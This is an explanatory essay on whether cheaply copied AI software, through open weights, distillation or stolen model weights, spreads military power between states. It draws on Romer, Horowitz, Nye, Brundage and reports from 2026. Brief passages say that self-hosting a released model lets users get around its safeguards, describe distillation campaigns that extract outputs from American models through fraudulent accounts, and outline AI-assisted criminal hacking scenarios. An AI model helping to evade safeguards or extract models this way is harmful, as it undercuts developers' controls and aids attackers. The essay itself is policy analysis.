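# Does Copyable Software Make AI Military Power Spread Quickly to Rivals?

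## What is copied, and what counts as spreading

In the study of war and international politics, diffusion means the spread of a technology from those who first have it to others. Rifles, railways and nuclear weapons all spread, some much faster than others. Artificial intelligence (AI) is unusual because much of a military AI system is software, which costs almost nothing to copy. Some writers, including the political scientist Joseph Nye and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage with his colleagues, expect cheap, copyable tools to give capability to many more people and groups. Whether military power spreads with the software is a separate question.

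Software can make up a large part of the difference between two weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) gives the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone flown remotely by a pilot. A version flown by an algorithm would look the same from the outside. A state that already owned similar drones and obtained the algorithm would, in theory, have the same weapon as the United States.

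### An aircraft carrier and a file

Economists divide the cost of making something into a fixed cost, which the maker pays once regardless of how many units it makes, and a marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. Aircraft carriers have a very high marginal cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Ford (CVN-78) Class Aircraft Carrier Program* (2025) puts the first ship of the US Navy's newest class, the Gerald R. Ford, at about $13.3 billion. The estimates for the next three are $13.2 billion, $14.2 billion and $15.2 billion. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, which accounts for some of the increase, but the cost of each additional ship is not approaching zero. The Navy estimated that ordering the third and fourth ships under one contract saved $2.9 billion, about a tenth of what the two would otherwise have cost.

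Other big warships follow the same pattern. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of government plans for US lawmakers, expects the first of a planned class of battleships to cost $23.4 billion and each later one $18 billion (Lendon, 2026, *Trump-class battleships could come with a $275 billion price tag*). Each later ship would still cost about three-quarters as much as the first.

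Money is not enough either. Only one American shipyard can build a large nuclear-powered carrier, and in 2019 it used about 2,000 suppliers. In *Challenges Facing the Navy’s and Coast Guard’s Shipbuilding Programs*, Labs (2026) told Congress that a Ford-class carrier now takes 10 to 11 years to build, up from 7 to 8 for the previous class, and that a generation of experienced shipyard workers has retired or soon will. A foreign navy that stole every drawing of the Ford would still need a shipyard, suppliers, welders and about a decade to build one.

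The drawings, by contrast, are what the economist Paul Romer calls nonrival, meaning that one party can use them without leaving less for others. A dry dock is rival because two ships cannot occupy it at once, and so is an hour of a welder's time. Romer built a theory of economic growth on this difference and later shared a Nobel prize for it. Romer (1990), in *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?*, uses the example of a turbine blade. General Electric may have spent millions of dollars on engineering to get the first drawing of its newest blade, but anyone with a photocopier can make the second for practically nothing.

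Romer points out that stealing a non-rival good is an odd sort of theft because the victim still has the good. When a firm illicitly acquired General Electric's drawings and formulas to make replacement blades, General Electric could still make them. Similarly, a rival that copies an AI program may become more capable, while the state it copied from loses none of its capability and may not notice.

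Skill can't be copied the way software can. Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) contrasts a design, which anyone can copy, with the ability to add. Teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first, and that person can be in only one place at a time. Copying a program therefore does not give an armed force people who know how to use it.

A non-rival good is not necessarily available to everyone. Romer calls a good excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, and he gives computer code as an example of a non-rival good that law, encryption or copy protection can make excludable. Foreign intelligence services do not respect copyright, so between hostile states the barriers that matter are technical protection and secrecy. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, makes a similar point about ideas in general. Any number of people could use an idea at once, but patents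 may stop them, and sometimes everyone forgets the idea, as happened with the concrete of ancient Rome. Copying software costs almost nothing, but only for someone who already has a copy to work from.

Romer's model also shows what a copy leaves undone. Suppose a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering on the design of a disk drive, then builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000 it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but nobody has to design the drive again. Write A for the non-rival inputs, X for the rival ones and F(A, X) for output. Then, for any multiple λ,

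F(A, λX) = λF(A, X).

With the same design, doubling the factories and workers doubles the output. In the military case, A is a piece of software and X is the drones, chips and crews that go with it. If a leader and a follower have the same A, but the leader has ten times as much X, the leader's output is ten times as large under the formula. That ratio shouldn't be taken literally, because war doesn't scale as neatly as disk drive production and a clever weaker side sometimes wins. But the formula shows that copying can remove the part of a lead that came from better software, but not the part that came from having more of everything else.

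### What an AI model is made of

Most current AI systems use a model that a developer has trained. Training starts with a very large set of adjustable numbers. A computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. The developer needs data, skilled engineers and a lot of compute (the processing power of specialised chips). Together these make up the fixed cost described above. The developer pays it once for each model, but may have to pay much of it again for a new version.

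Training produces a final set of numbers, which engineers call the weights. The weights are stored in files that anyone with access can copy. They are the non-rival part of the system, like the turbine drawing.

To get anything from the weights, someone has to run them. This step, called inference, calculates an output from a new input, such as a frame of drone video or a question in plain English, and it uses compute every time. Chips are rival goods because one that is fully occupied with video from one drone cannot process video from another. So although the marginal cost of copying a model's file is near zero, the marginal cost of running it as a working service is well above zero.

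Horowitz wrote in 2018 that the more complex an algorithm is, the more computing hardware its makers need up front to train it, while the finished algorithm can run without that hardware and on much less power. That comparison still holds for a single use. But he was writing about narrow systems, such as programs that recognise images or play Go. A large model today can need a cluster of expensive chips just to run, and that expense continues for as long as anyone uses it.

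### Three things that "diffusion" can mean

A claim that some military AI "has spread" to a rival may mean that the rival has the software, that its forces can use the software well, or that it has gained military power relative to others. The last of these is the sense that matters for war and deterrence.

A military may own a finished weapon and still not be ready to use it. The Gerald R. Ford entered service in July 2017 but did not begin its first deployment until October 2022, after more work on its weapons elevators and other technical faults, according to the Congressional Research Service. Citing a Congressional Budget Office study, Roza (2026) reports in *Trump-class battleship could cost almost as much as an aircraft carrier* that the US Navy has 65 logistics and support ships in commission but only enough people to crew 50 of them. If the navy that ordered these ships has trouble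 putting them to use, there is at least as much reason to doubt that a state can use a program it has merely downloaded or stolen.

A state can use copied software successfully and still lose power relative to its rival. Suppose two neighbouring states search for enemy vehicles with drones, and staff on each side watch the video by eye. The stronger state finds 40 vehicles a day and the weaker one finds 10. The stronger state then trains a model that spots vehicles in video, and within a week the weaker one steals an exact copy. The stronger state has enough drones and chips to run the model on every video feed, and it finds 200 vehicles a day. The weaker state can run it on only a few feeds and finds 20. Its count has doubled but has fallen from a quarter of its neighbour's to a tenth.

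The theft was still worthwhile for the weaker state, which would otherwise have stayed at 10 against 200, a twentieth. It left the gap narrower than if the leader had kept the model to itself, though still wider than before the model existed. Scholars speak of a levelling effect when the gap in military power between leaders and followers shrinks, and some of the disagreement over whether AI has one is probably about which comparison to make.

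If the weaker state had owned plenty of drones and chips and lacked only people to watch the video, the same stolen file might have brought it close to parity. The example shows only that having the file does not by itself determine how much military power a state gains.

Outsiders can often confirm only that a country possesses a technology, and sometimes not even that. Satellites can photograph an aircraft carrier during the years it spends under construction. Progress with AI is much harder to observe, and Horowitz expects governments to respond by assuming the worst about their rivals. Governments may therefore fear a capability before their rivals have it.

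### How long a lead lasts

The balance of power is the distribution of strength among states. It is relative, so a state can improve its forces every year and still lose ground to one that improves faster. A first-mover advantage is the benefit a state gets from having a capability before its rivals do. Horowitz links the two through the speed of diffusion. The first state to use a technology can keep its edge for some time if the technology spreads slowly, but being first is worth less if others can adopt it quickly.

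Horowitz expects capabilities that consist mostly of hardware to spread more slowly than those that consist mostly of software, especially when each unit is expensive. His example is the aircraft carrier, which only rich and powerful states adopt. AI belongs partly to both categories, because training it requires computing hardware. If that hardware stays beyond the reach of companies in most countries, he argues, AI will spread mainly through trade, deliberate agreements between governments, or espionage. He says later research has found the spread of military technology to be far more complicated than the quick imitation between states that Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international politics, had suggested.

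It matters which of the three meanings of spreading a claim about speed refers to. Suppose a leader finishes training a model and needs 24 months to adopt it across its forces, while a rival copies the weights after 6 months. If the rival also needs 24 months to adopt the model, it is ready in month 30, and the leader's advantage lasts 6 months. If the rival needs 60 months, it is ready in month 66, and the advantage lasts three and a half years. If it needs only 12 months, it is ready in month 18, six months before the leader. The length of the lead is the time to copy plus the rival's time to adopt, minus the leader's time to adopt, and easy copying shortens only the first of these.

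A state that continuously improves its models and stays 6 months ahead keeps its advantage even if rivals eventually copy each version. The value of that lead depends on whether 6 months of progress makes a noticeable difference in battle. For some tasks an older model may be adequate, so the lead would have little practical value.

### From file to advantage

A rival must complete five steps before a copyable file changes the balance of power. The order is not strict, since an armed force may reorganise around a model before it has one, but a rival that fails at any one step gains little from the others.

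1. **Obtain.** The follower gets the capability by downloading it, buying it, stealing it or building its own. The near-zero marginal cost of software applies here, and only to those who can reach an original.
2. **Run.** The follower finds the chips and electricity for inference, in the quantity its forces need and where they need it. That may mean a data centre, or a small processor on board a drone.
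3. **Integrate.** Its forces connect the model to their own sensors, communications and weapons, train people to work with it, and change their procedures so that somebody acts on what it produces.
4. **Sustain.** Its industry replaces the drones and chips that a war uses up, and its engineers update the software as the enemy adapts.
5. **Gain an advantage.** The follower ends up stronger relative to its rivals, who have been going through the same steps, perhaps with more money and an earlier start.

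## The argument that copyable software spreads military power

According to one argument, AI will narrow the gap between strong and weak states because the leader can't stay ahead for long if rivals can cheaply copy the software that makes an armed force better. No author discussed here defends every step of this argument, and all of them put limits on it. Nye argued that a low price of entry moves power towards smaller players. Brundage and his colleagues argued that AI spreads quickly, and Horowitz worked out how rapid spread would affect the ranking of states.

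### Cheap entry in cyberspace

*Cyber Power* (Nye, 2010), which is about computer networks and was written well before the current wave of AI, divides cyberspace into two layers. The physical layer consists of cables, routers and servers. These are rival goods, and Nye says they have rising marginal costs. They are also located in some government's territory, so the police can seize them. The informational layer is the data and software that run on this equipment. In this layer, costs are low and governments have trouble enforcing their laws.

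An attacker can reach the expensive layer through the cheap one, so someone with very little money can do a lot of damage. Nye reports that criminals rent out botnets, networks of hijacked computers that can swamp a website with traffic, for a few hundred dollars. A hacker in the Philippines released the "Love Bug" virus, which by one estimate cost its victims $15 billion. Contesting control of the sea costs far more than such attacks, and Nye concludes that the largest powers probably won't dominate cyberspace as they have dominated the sea and the air.

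Governments still have the advantage of controlling the territory that communications cables run through. After riots in Xinjiang in 2009, the Chinese government cut 19 million people off from text messages, international calls and all but a few websites.

Nye expects the gap to narrow partly because tools are cheap, but also because large states depend on complicated systems that are easy to disrupt, while a lone hacker has very little to disrupt. Some of the narrowing would therefore happen even if nobody copied anything, so *Cyber Power* supports the copying argument less strongly than it first appears to.

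Nye doesn't expect the gap to close, either. Anyone can download a kit for a simple attack, but exploiting a flaw that nobody has yet patched takes much more skill. Getting into a defence communications system may take a large intelligence agency that can break in physically or crack strong encryption. A teenage hacker and a large government can both do considerable damage, but he insists that this doesn't make them equally powerful.

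### AI and the price of an attack

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) made a similar case about AI in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The 26 authors, from universities, think tanks and technology organisations including OpenAI, listed the properties of AI that matter most for security.

Two of these properties, efficiency and scalability, explain why an attacker would want AI. The authors call a system efficient if, once trained, it can complete a task more quickly or cheaply than a human could. They call it scalable if adding computing power or making more copies would let it complete many more instances of the task. A typical face recognition program is both, because its owner can apply it to many camera feeds for much less than it would cost to hire people to watch them. This definition of efficiency doesn't count the time, data and computation needed to learn a task,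 and the authors thought humans still learned most tasks far more efficiently than machines by that measure.

The argument rests mainly on how rapidly AI software and research spread. Brundage and colleagues accept that attackers may find powerful computers and drones expensive, but say that software and scientific findings are generally much easier to obtain. Other researchers reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks, and many papers came with their source code. Brundage and colleagues thought governments would probably find it difficult to limit the spread of a particular development if they ever wanted to.

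Copying a trained model's weights saves a rival the fixed cost of training, which it would still have to pay if it had only learned the method from a paper. Open AI research therefore helps a rival less than a stolen or downloaded model would.

The authors infer from these properties that more people will be able to carry out a given attack, that attackers will be able to repeat it more often, and that some targets will become worth attacking. Their main example is spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a fraudulent message tailored to one victim. The attacker has to find a suitable victim, research that person's friends and colleagues, and write something plausible. If software did most of this work, the attacker might not need to speak the victim's language and could send tailored messages in bulk.

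Brundage and colleagues point out that copyable software may also help groups that already have the resources for an attack, by letting them carry it out much more often. As with the two states searching for enemy vehicles, the same program could narrow or widen the gap between a small gang and a large intelligence agency.

The authors also note that cheap hardware, like software, is making attacks cheaper. The Islamic State was able to attack from the air because hobby drones had become cheap and were easy to load with explosives. Copyable software contributed little to this spread of military power.

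They focus on attackers throughout and don't ask whether one great power can catch up with another. They leave out the effects of competition between rival groups, such as races that erode safety, which they consider important but beyond their scope. In one of their invented scenarios, major corporations and parts of some Western governments use a new AI method for finding software flaws to protect their own systems. A year or two later, organised crime groups adopt the method, infect hundreds of millions of devices and force tens of millions of people to pay €300 each.

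These criminals do enormous harm despite being far weaker than a state. An attacker needs a tool good enough to beat some victim's defences, but a state seeking parity has to match a rival that is also improving. Evidence that AI helps attackers do harm is therefore not evidence that it helps states reach parity.

Nye's later remarks on AI fit this distinction. In *Artificial intelligence and national security* (2024), a Project Syndicate column published in the Oman Observer, he wrote that AI lowers costs and barriers to entry for terrorists and other "bad actors". But he assessed China by its inputs, writing that it had plenty of data and engineers but lagged in the advanced chips that American export controls were keeping from it. The experts he met that summer thought China was a year or two behind the United States, and he didn't suggest that copying software would close the gap.

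The two older arguments don't depend on a marginal cost of zero either. Nye calls costs in the informational layer low, and he quotes another writer's remark that a single attack is "almost cost free." Brundage and colleagues write about how easily attackers can get software, and their idea of scale includes adding computing power, which costs money. "Zero marginal cost" is an interpretation of these arguments. The marginal cost mentioned in Nye's 2024 column is the cost of resurrecting a virus similar to smallpox, which a RAND study put at as little as $100,000.

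### Copying skill

A better argument for levelling is that AI might make expertise copyable too. Romer's contrast between designs and skills suggests that a follower will run short of skilled people even if it has all the software. AI blurs that contrast, because if a model can do what a good team of hackers does, anyone who can run a copy has something like that team.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) applies this reasoning to computer security. An organisation that is ahead today because it employs many exceptional experts would lose that advantage if others had AI with comparable expertise. The paper concludes that AI could make competitors more equal in both attack and defence. It also suggests that it may take only a few innovations to make the leading country's AI obsolete.

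This seems to be the most promising way for a follower to turn software into military power, because it addresses a shortage that would otherwise hold the follower back. But the paper acknowledges that AI may be expensive to use. Software that supplies expertise also helps more with computer work than with crewing a ship or repairing a tank under fire, so the argument is stronger for cyber operations than for armed forces in general.

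### Horowitz's two scenarios

Horowitz applies the argument to the balance of power between states. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, he describes two scenarios and says it is too early to know which will happen, so he doesn't predict that AI will have a levelling effect. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, trace the levelling claim to Horowitz and another political scientist, Daniel Drezner. They dispute the claim but note that it follows from only one of Horowitz's scenarios.

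In the first scenario, the AI that armed forces need is closely related to civilian AI. Companies around the world already have commercial reasons to develop it, and when one succeeds, others imitate it for profit. Horowitz thinks companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could become leaders or fast followers, and governments find it easier to draw on companies that already have a civilian market. Developers also give away a good deal of software, as Google did in 2015 when it released TensorFlow, its software for building machine learning systems.

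Horowitz compares this with 19th-century railways. Railways let armies move and concentrate troops much faster, but commercial demand for fast shipping helped build dense networks around the world. No country could easily keep a lasting military advantage from them. If AI develops in the same way, he expects first-mover advantages to shrink and gaps in military capabilities to narrow between states, including the United States and China.

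Some of the states that would gain are already rich. Australia, Canada and many European countries have plenty of capital but often struggle to recruit soldiers, so machines that can replace soldiers are attractive to them. A poor country with many potential recruits would presumably gain less from the same technology. Even in this scenario, AI might narrow the gap between the strongest states and rich middle powers without helping poorer states much.

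Horowitz also expects that armed forces with AI of about the same quality may try to gain an advantage through quantity. This would bring back large numbers of cheaper weapons after decades in which the leading militaries bought fewer and better ones. This looks like an objection to levelling, though he doesn't present it as one. In Romer's terms, if quick copying gives every state the same A, they compete over X. The contest would move from software to production, where a state with more factories has a head start. Cheap drones might still let a smaller state compete where it could never afford advanced fighters.

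In the second scenario, the most valuable military AI comes out of research that only armed forces do. Rivals would have to steal it, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb, or imitate whatever they could observe. Horowitz gives several reasons why this might be difficult:

- Advanced military systems are complex, and building them may require classified information and components that nobody sells commercially.
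- Some applications have no obvious civilian counterpart. His example is battle management software that coordinates a whole military operation at machine speed.
- Where a civilian counterpart does exist, as with image recognition, the military version may still need protection against jamming, hacking and deliberate deception by an enemy.

Early adopters could then keep substantial first-mover advantages. Horowitz expects this scenario to produce upheaval among the leading military powers, such as the United States, China and Russia, but no broader levelling. China might overtake the United States in some area, for example by developing or accepting battle management software sooner, while most other countries remained shut out. He expects even military AI to be easier to copy than stealth aircraft, which he regards as an outlier in military history.

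Horowitz argues that the cost of computing could slow the spread of AI in either scenario and could help already powerful militaries become more powerful. Today's large models meet one of his conditions for fast spread because they are commercial products, but they also meet one of his conditions for slow spread because developing them takes enormous amounts of computing.

Both scenarios could also come true for different programs. A rival might get good image recognition from its own technology companies within months but spend many years trying to match another state's battle management system. The question of whether "military AI" spreads quickly may therefore be too broad.

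### Ideas that cross borders in weeks

Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a research scientist at the US Army's Cyber Institute, sets out a newer version of the argument in *You Can't Stockpile AI* (2026), an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He argues that new methods cross borders through open papers, researchers who change countries, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He calls this "idea fluidity". He writes that a rival can replicate an AI breakthrough in months or even weeks, compared with years or decades for breakthroughs in earlier contests.

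Dotterrer contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for generations, yet few states have built a bomb, because governments can physically deny their rivals enriched uranium and precision manufacturing equipment. The chips that run AI are commercial goods that many countries already have, and he considers American export controls on them porous.

Dotterrer's evidence comes mostly from language models, and it concerns only whether others can obtain the models, not whether they can use them militarily. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside developers produced improved and smaller versions within weeks. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which he says rivalled the best American systems although its developers had limited access to chips. He estimates that open-weight models are about three months behind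 the best available, and says frontier capabilities can run on consumer hardware within a year.

Dotterrer recognises this but doesn't conclude that military power will even out. If nobody can monopolise the ideas, he argues, the advantage goes to whoever has the computing power, skilled people and organisation to use them first. A model that works well in a data centre in Virginia is no use to a ship that has lost its connection and can't run the model on board.

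Adapting a model to a particular military problem also takes tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't copy like a file. The US Army has a programme that trains officers to do this work, but Dotterrer reports that the Army promotes its graduates less readily than other officers. He was in the programme's first cohort, so he knows it well but also has a personal interest in how its graduates are treated.

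The US Department of Defense now wants to integrate commercial models within thirty days of their public release. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Dotterrer treats that kind of speed as decisive, and he thinks Chinese institutions have an edge because the government designed them to move civilian technology into military use. On this view, ideas that spread quickly could let China overtake the United States without narrowing the gap between either country and the rest of the world.

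His claim that governments cannot effectively deny rivals chips is in some tension with his claim that computing power helps decide who wins. The two are compatible if rivals can easily get enough chips to take part but would struggle to get enough to win, which seems to be what he means.

Brundage returned to the subject in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania about the race to build AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Unlike Dotterrer, who emphasises openness, Brundage emphasises theft, and he argues that leading AI companies are far from ready to stop a sophisticated state from stealing their technology. Even if the United States stays ahead, he expects other states to be close behind "by default", held back mainly by how much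 computing power they have to adapt and run their systems.

Brundage hopes to change this default. He thinks the United States and China share an interest in preventing smaller states and terrorists from stealing the most capable models, and he proposes common security standards. If such standards could work, rapid spread is partly a result of poor security and not an unavoidable property of software.

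He argues that a non-state group doesn't need the world's best model to design a new pathogen or launch a crippling cyberattack, and he expects a "good enough" model to reach such groups well before effective safeguards are in place. In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps shares Horowitz's concern that states can't easily see how advanced their rivals are, and she worries that this uncertainty will cause miscalculation.

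### The argument, premise by premise

The argument needs something like the following premises to show that cheap copying quickly narrows the gap in military power between states. The label after each premise shows whether it is about possessing the software or about the power a state gets from it.

1. Once a developer has built a piece of AI software, another copy costs almost nothing. (Possession)
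2. Rivals can obtain an original to copy, or build an equivalent from published work, within months. (Possession)
3. Rivals can do the same with each new version, so they never fall far behind. (Possession)
4. Rivals have enough chips and electricity to run the software on the scale that their forces need. (Power)
5. Their forces can fit the software to their own weapons and procedures about as quickly and as well as the leader's forces can. (Power)
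6. Better software accounts for a large part of the leader's military superiority. (Power)
7. The leader doesn't gain more from the same software through its larger stock of weapons, chips and factories. (Power)

Conclusion: AI quickly narrows the gap in military power between leaders and followers.

The authors discussed here mostly offer evidence about possessing the software. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on when developers should release open-weight models, also separates possession from effective use, contrasting the ease of copying weights with the compute, data, people and workflows needed to use them effectively. Horowitz's adoption capacity theory, which concerns the money and reorganisation that a military innovation requires, is relevant to the same premises.

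Someone who rejects the conclusion can still accept much of the argument. If attackers can get a model, run it on a modest scale and use it competently, more of them can do serious harm. Nye and Brundage say roughly this about terrorists and criminals. Such harm doesn't require attackers to match a leading state in speed or quantity.

Copying software can bring a follower close to the leader's military power only under further conditions, including that software explains much of the leader's superiority. Suppose a leader's air force can strike 100 targets a day and a follower's can strike 40, and that better software accounts for 15 of the 60 that separate them. If the follower copies the software and uses it perfectly, it reaches 55. If software accounted for 50 of the 60, the follower would reach 90, nearly equal to the leader.

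Even a large change in these numbers might not matter much between nuclear powers. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a state that gained a massive advantage in conventional forces from AI still couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

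## How a rival obtains a capability, and how long it takes

The levelling argument holds only if rivals can get AI software within months, and can do so again with every new version. In measurements from 2026, the best freely downloadable models were about three to eight months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights and sell access over the internet, so "within months" looks about right for ordinary commercial AI. It is less clear that rivals can keep up, because a lag of several months can mean a large difference in ability, and American developers have begun to withhold some of their most capable models from the public.

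A rival can build its own equivalent, hire people who know how to build one, download a model, train its own model on another model's answers, or steal the weights. The capability it gets depends a good deal on the method it uses.

### Building an equivalent

A rival can learn a method from published research but must still find the chips, data and engineers to use it. Even when a developer publishes nothing, a rival that sees its algorithm work learns that the task is possible and gets a better idea of which research to fund. Horowitz, in the 2020 essay *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, calls this "vicarious knowledge" and expects it to help keep first-mover advantages small. To keep this help from rivals, a developer would have to hide its results as well as its methods, which a company with a product to sell can't do.

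The record of recent models gives some support for this. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of scores on the WeirdML benchmark, it took more than a year for an open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, to match OpenAI's GPT-4. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which did much better on hard problems because it reasoned at length before answering. Only four months later DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open model of that type. R1 isn't a clean example of vicarious knowledge, though, because US agencies allege that DeepSeek also trained it on the outputs of American models.

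Followers also seem to need less computation than leaders. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5 on a general index of capability less than six months after GPT-5 came out. The index is compiled by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, which estimates that Kimi K2.5 used less than a tenth of GPT-5's training computation. Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and neither figure includes the research that came before the final training run. Even so, the difference is large enough that a follower probably doesn't need as much computation as the leader to get close.

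Papers rarely record everything a team learned, such as which experiments failed. Engineers take that knowledge with them when they change employers. The new employer gets the know-how by paying a salary, but it doesn't get the model weights, the data or the chips. The old employer loses some expertise, which doesn't happen when a file is copied, although the colleagues who stay usually know much of the same. Contracts and visa rules can slow such moves, but engineers who do move still have what they learned.

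Horowitz expected in 2020 that the shortage of AI specialists would ease as universities around the world trained more of them. The AI developer Z.ai fits that expectation, since researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in Beijing in 2019. A country with universities like that may not need to recruit specialists from the leading country.

### Downloading the weights

A rival that downloads an open-weight model pays nothing for training. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why armed forces might want such models. Users can inspect and modify the weights and run the model on their own machines. A defence ministry can therefore retrain it on classified data without giving that data to the developer, and can later switch maintenance contractors.

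Downloading a model is easy once its weights are public. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, downloaded them from a public website and completed a set of tests on its own cloud servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, about three weeks after the release. CAISI had recent Nvidia chips, and a poorer user could have downloaded the file just as quickly but might have struggled to run it.

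Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the model or switch it off. CAISI warns that people who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust. The only effective way to keep rivals from using a model is not to publish its weights.

A developer may publish anything from a paper describing its method to a model's weights, training data and code. Someone who has only the weights can adapt the model but can't rebuild it from scratch, so they still depend on the developer for the next version, which the developer may decide not to publish. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through an API, an online connection to a model running on the developer's computers. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus the same way, although Alibaba has published the weights of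 other Qwen models.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer needs only these outputs, which the teacher's owner sells to customers, and never sees the teacher's weights.

Distillation is a legitimate and common technique. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that leading developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil somebody else's model against the owner's terms.

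According to a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. But it can preserve selected skills in a smaller system that costs less to run. For many military purposes, a rival may want only those skills.

A student also can't learn from answers the teacher refuses to give. This may be one reason Moonshot's Kimi K3 did poorly at hacking when the American and British governments tested it in July 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the result. The public versions of the leading American models have safeguards that block much offensive cyber work, so a developer relying on their answers would find few good examples, though nobody has shown that this happened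 with Kimi K3.

Another limit of distillation is that the teacher model has to exist first, so a follower that relied on distillation completely would always be somewhat behind. But no serious developer relies on it completely, and one that combined the best skills of several teachers with its own research might overtake any single teacher in some fields.

### The campaigns alleged in 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Anthropic claimed that they had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions.

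The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* gives Anthropic's figures for exchanges with Claude as more than 13 million for MiniMax, more than 3.4 million for Moonshot and more than 150,000 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, therefore accounted for about 1 per cent of the total. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a model learned, since a few thousand well-chosen answers could be more useful than a million routine ones. Still, it's hard to believe that 150,000 exchanges account for most of what DeepSeek's models can do.

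In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a much broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list of accused companies. They claimed that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They called distillation the core of the companies' AI development strategy and said it had greatly shortened their development times.

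That last claim matters most for the speed of diffusion, but the public evidence for it is thin. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic has now attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs, but notes that the disclosures don't measure how large a part distillation plays in Chinese AI as a whole. The accusers also have an interest in the answer, since American developers would like protection from cheaper competitors and the agencies work for China's main rival.

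Reuters found better evidence that the practice is widespread. Its journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They found researchers using American models to produce training material, companies writing software to automate the work, and Beijing encouraging distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. The documents don't show how much of this broke anyone's terms of use, and a university that distils a small model for a factory isn't necessarily catching up with the best American models.

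According to The Straits Times, US officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China warned in September that it would take "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models.

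The United States has so far responded mostly with warnings and technical defences. In an April memorandum, the White House accused China of deliberate campaigns to extract American capabilities. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information about suspected distillation. In July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions were "on the table", as was the Entity List, which restricts exports to the foreign organisations named on it. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the government had put none of the accused developers on that list over distillation by mid-October. Anthropic had meanwhile changed how its models handle their reasoning, to make it harder for outsiders to extract.

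Such defences can make distillation harder but probably can't stop it. A company that sells answers to millions of customers has to work out which of them are collecting training data. Martindale notes that data passed through third parties is much harder to control than direct queries.

### Stealing the weights

A rival that steals a model's weights gets the complete model, including whatever the owner hid from the public, and pays only for the intelligence operation. Good security can prevent theft, but the owner can't recall a stolen copy, just as it can't recall an openly released one.

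A state that steals a model does not get the training data, the engineers or the experience of building it, so a single theft yields a single version. Epoch's figures give a rough idea of how long that version would stay valuable. If open-weight models match the best closed model after about four months, a state that steals today's best model and does not improve it will by then have a model no better than one anyone can download. If the lag is eight months, the stolen copy would keep its value for twice as long. For a lasting benefit, the thief would need to break in repeatedly or learn enough from the stolen model to speed up its own research.

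Outsiders can't easily judge how hard such a theft would be. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, describes 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defines five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. A year later, Brundage expressed doubts about the leading companies' security, which suggests that they hadn't reached that level.

Stealing a model's weights is probably still difficult for companies in 2026. The distillation campaigns are slight evidence of this, because a company that could take Claude's weights would have little reason to question Claude millions of times through thousands of false accounts. But an intelligence agency has more resources, and it would have every reason to keep a successful theft secret.

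### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates of the lag come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for AI models. An evaluator scores a follower's current model, then finds when a leading model first reached that score.

Epoch AI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI models released more than eight months apart. An earlier estimate of its was three months and about 7 points.

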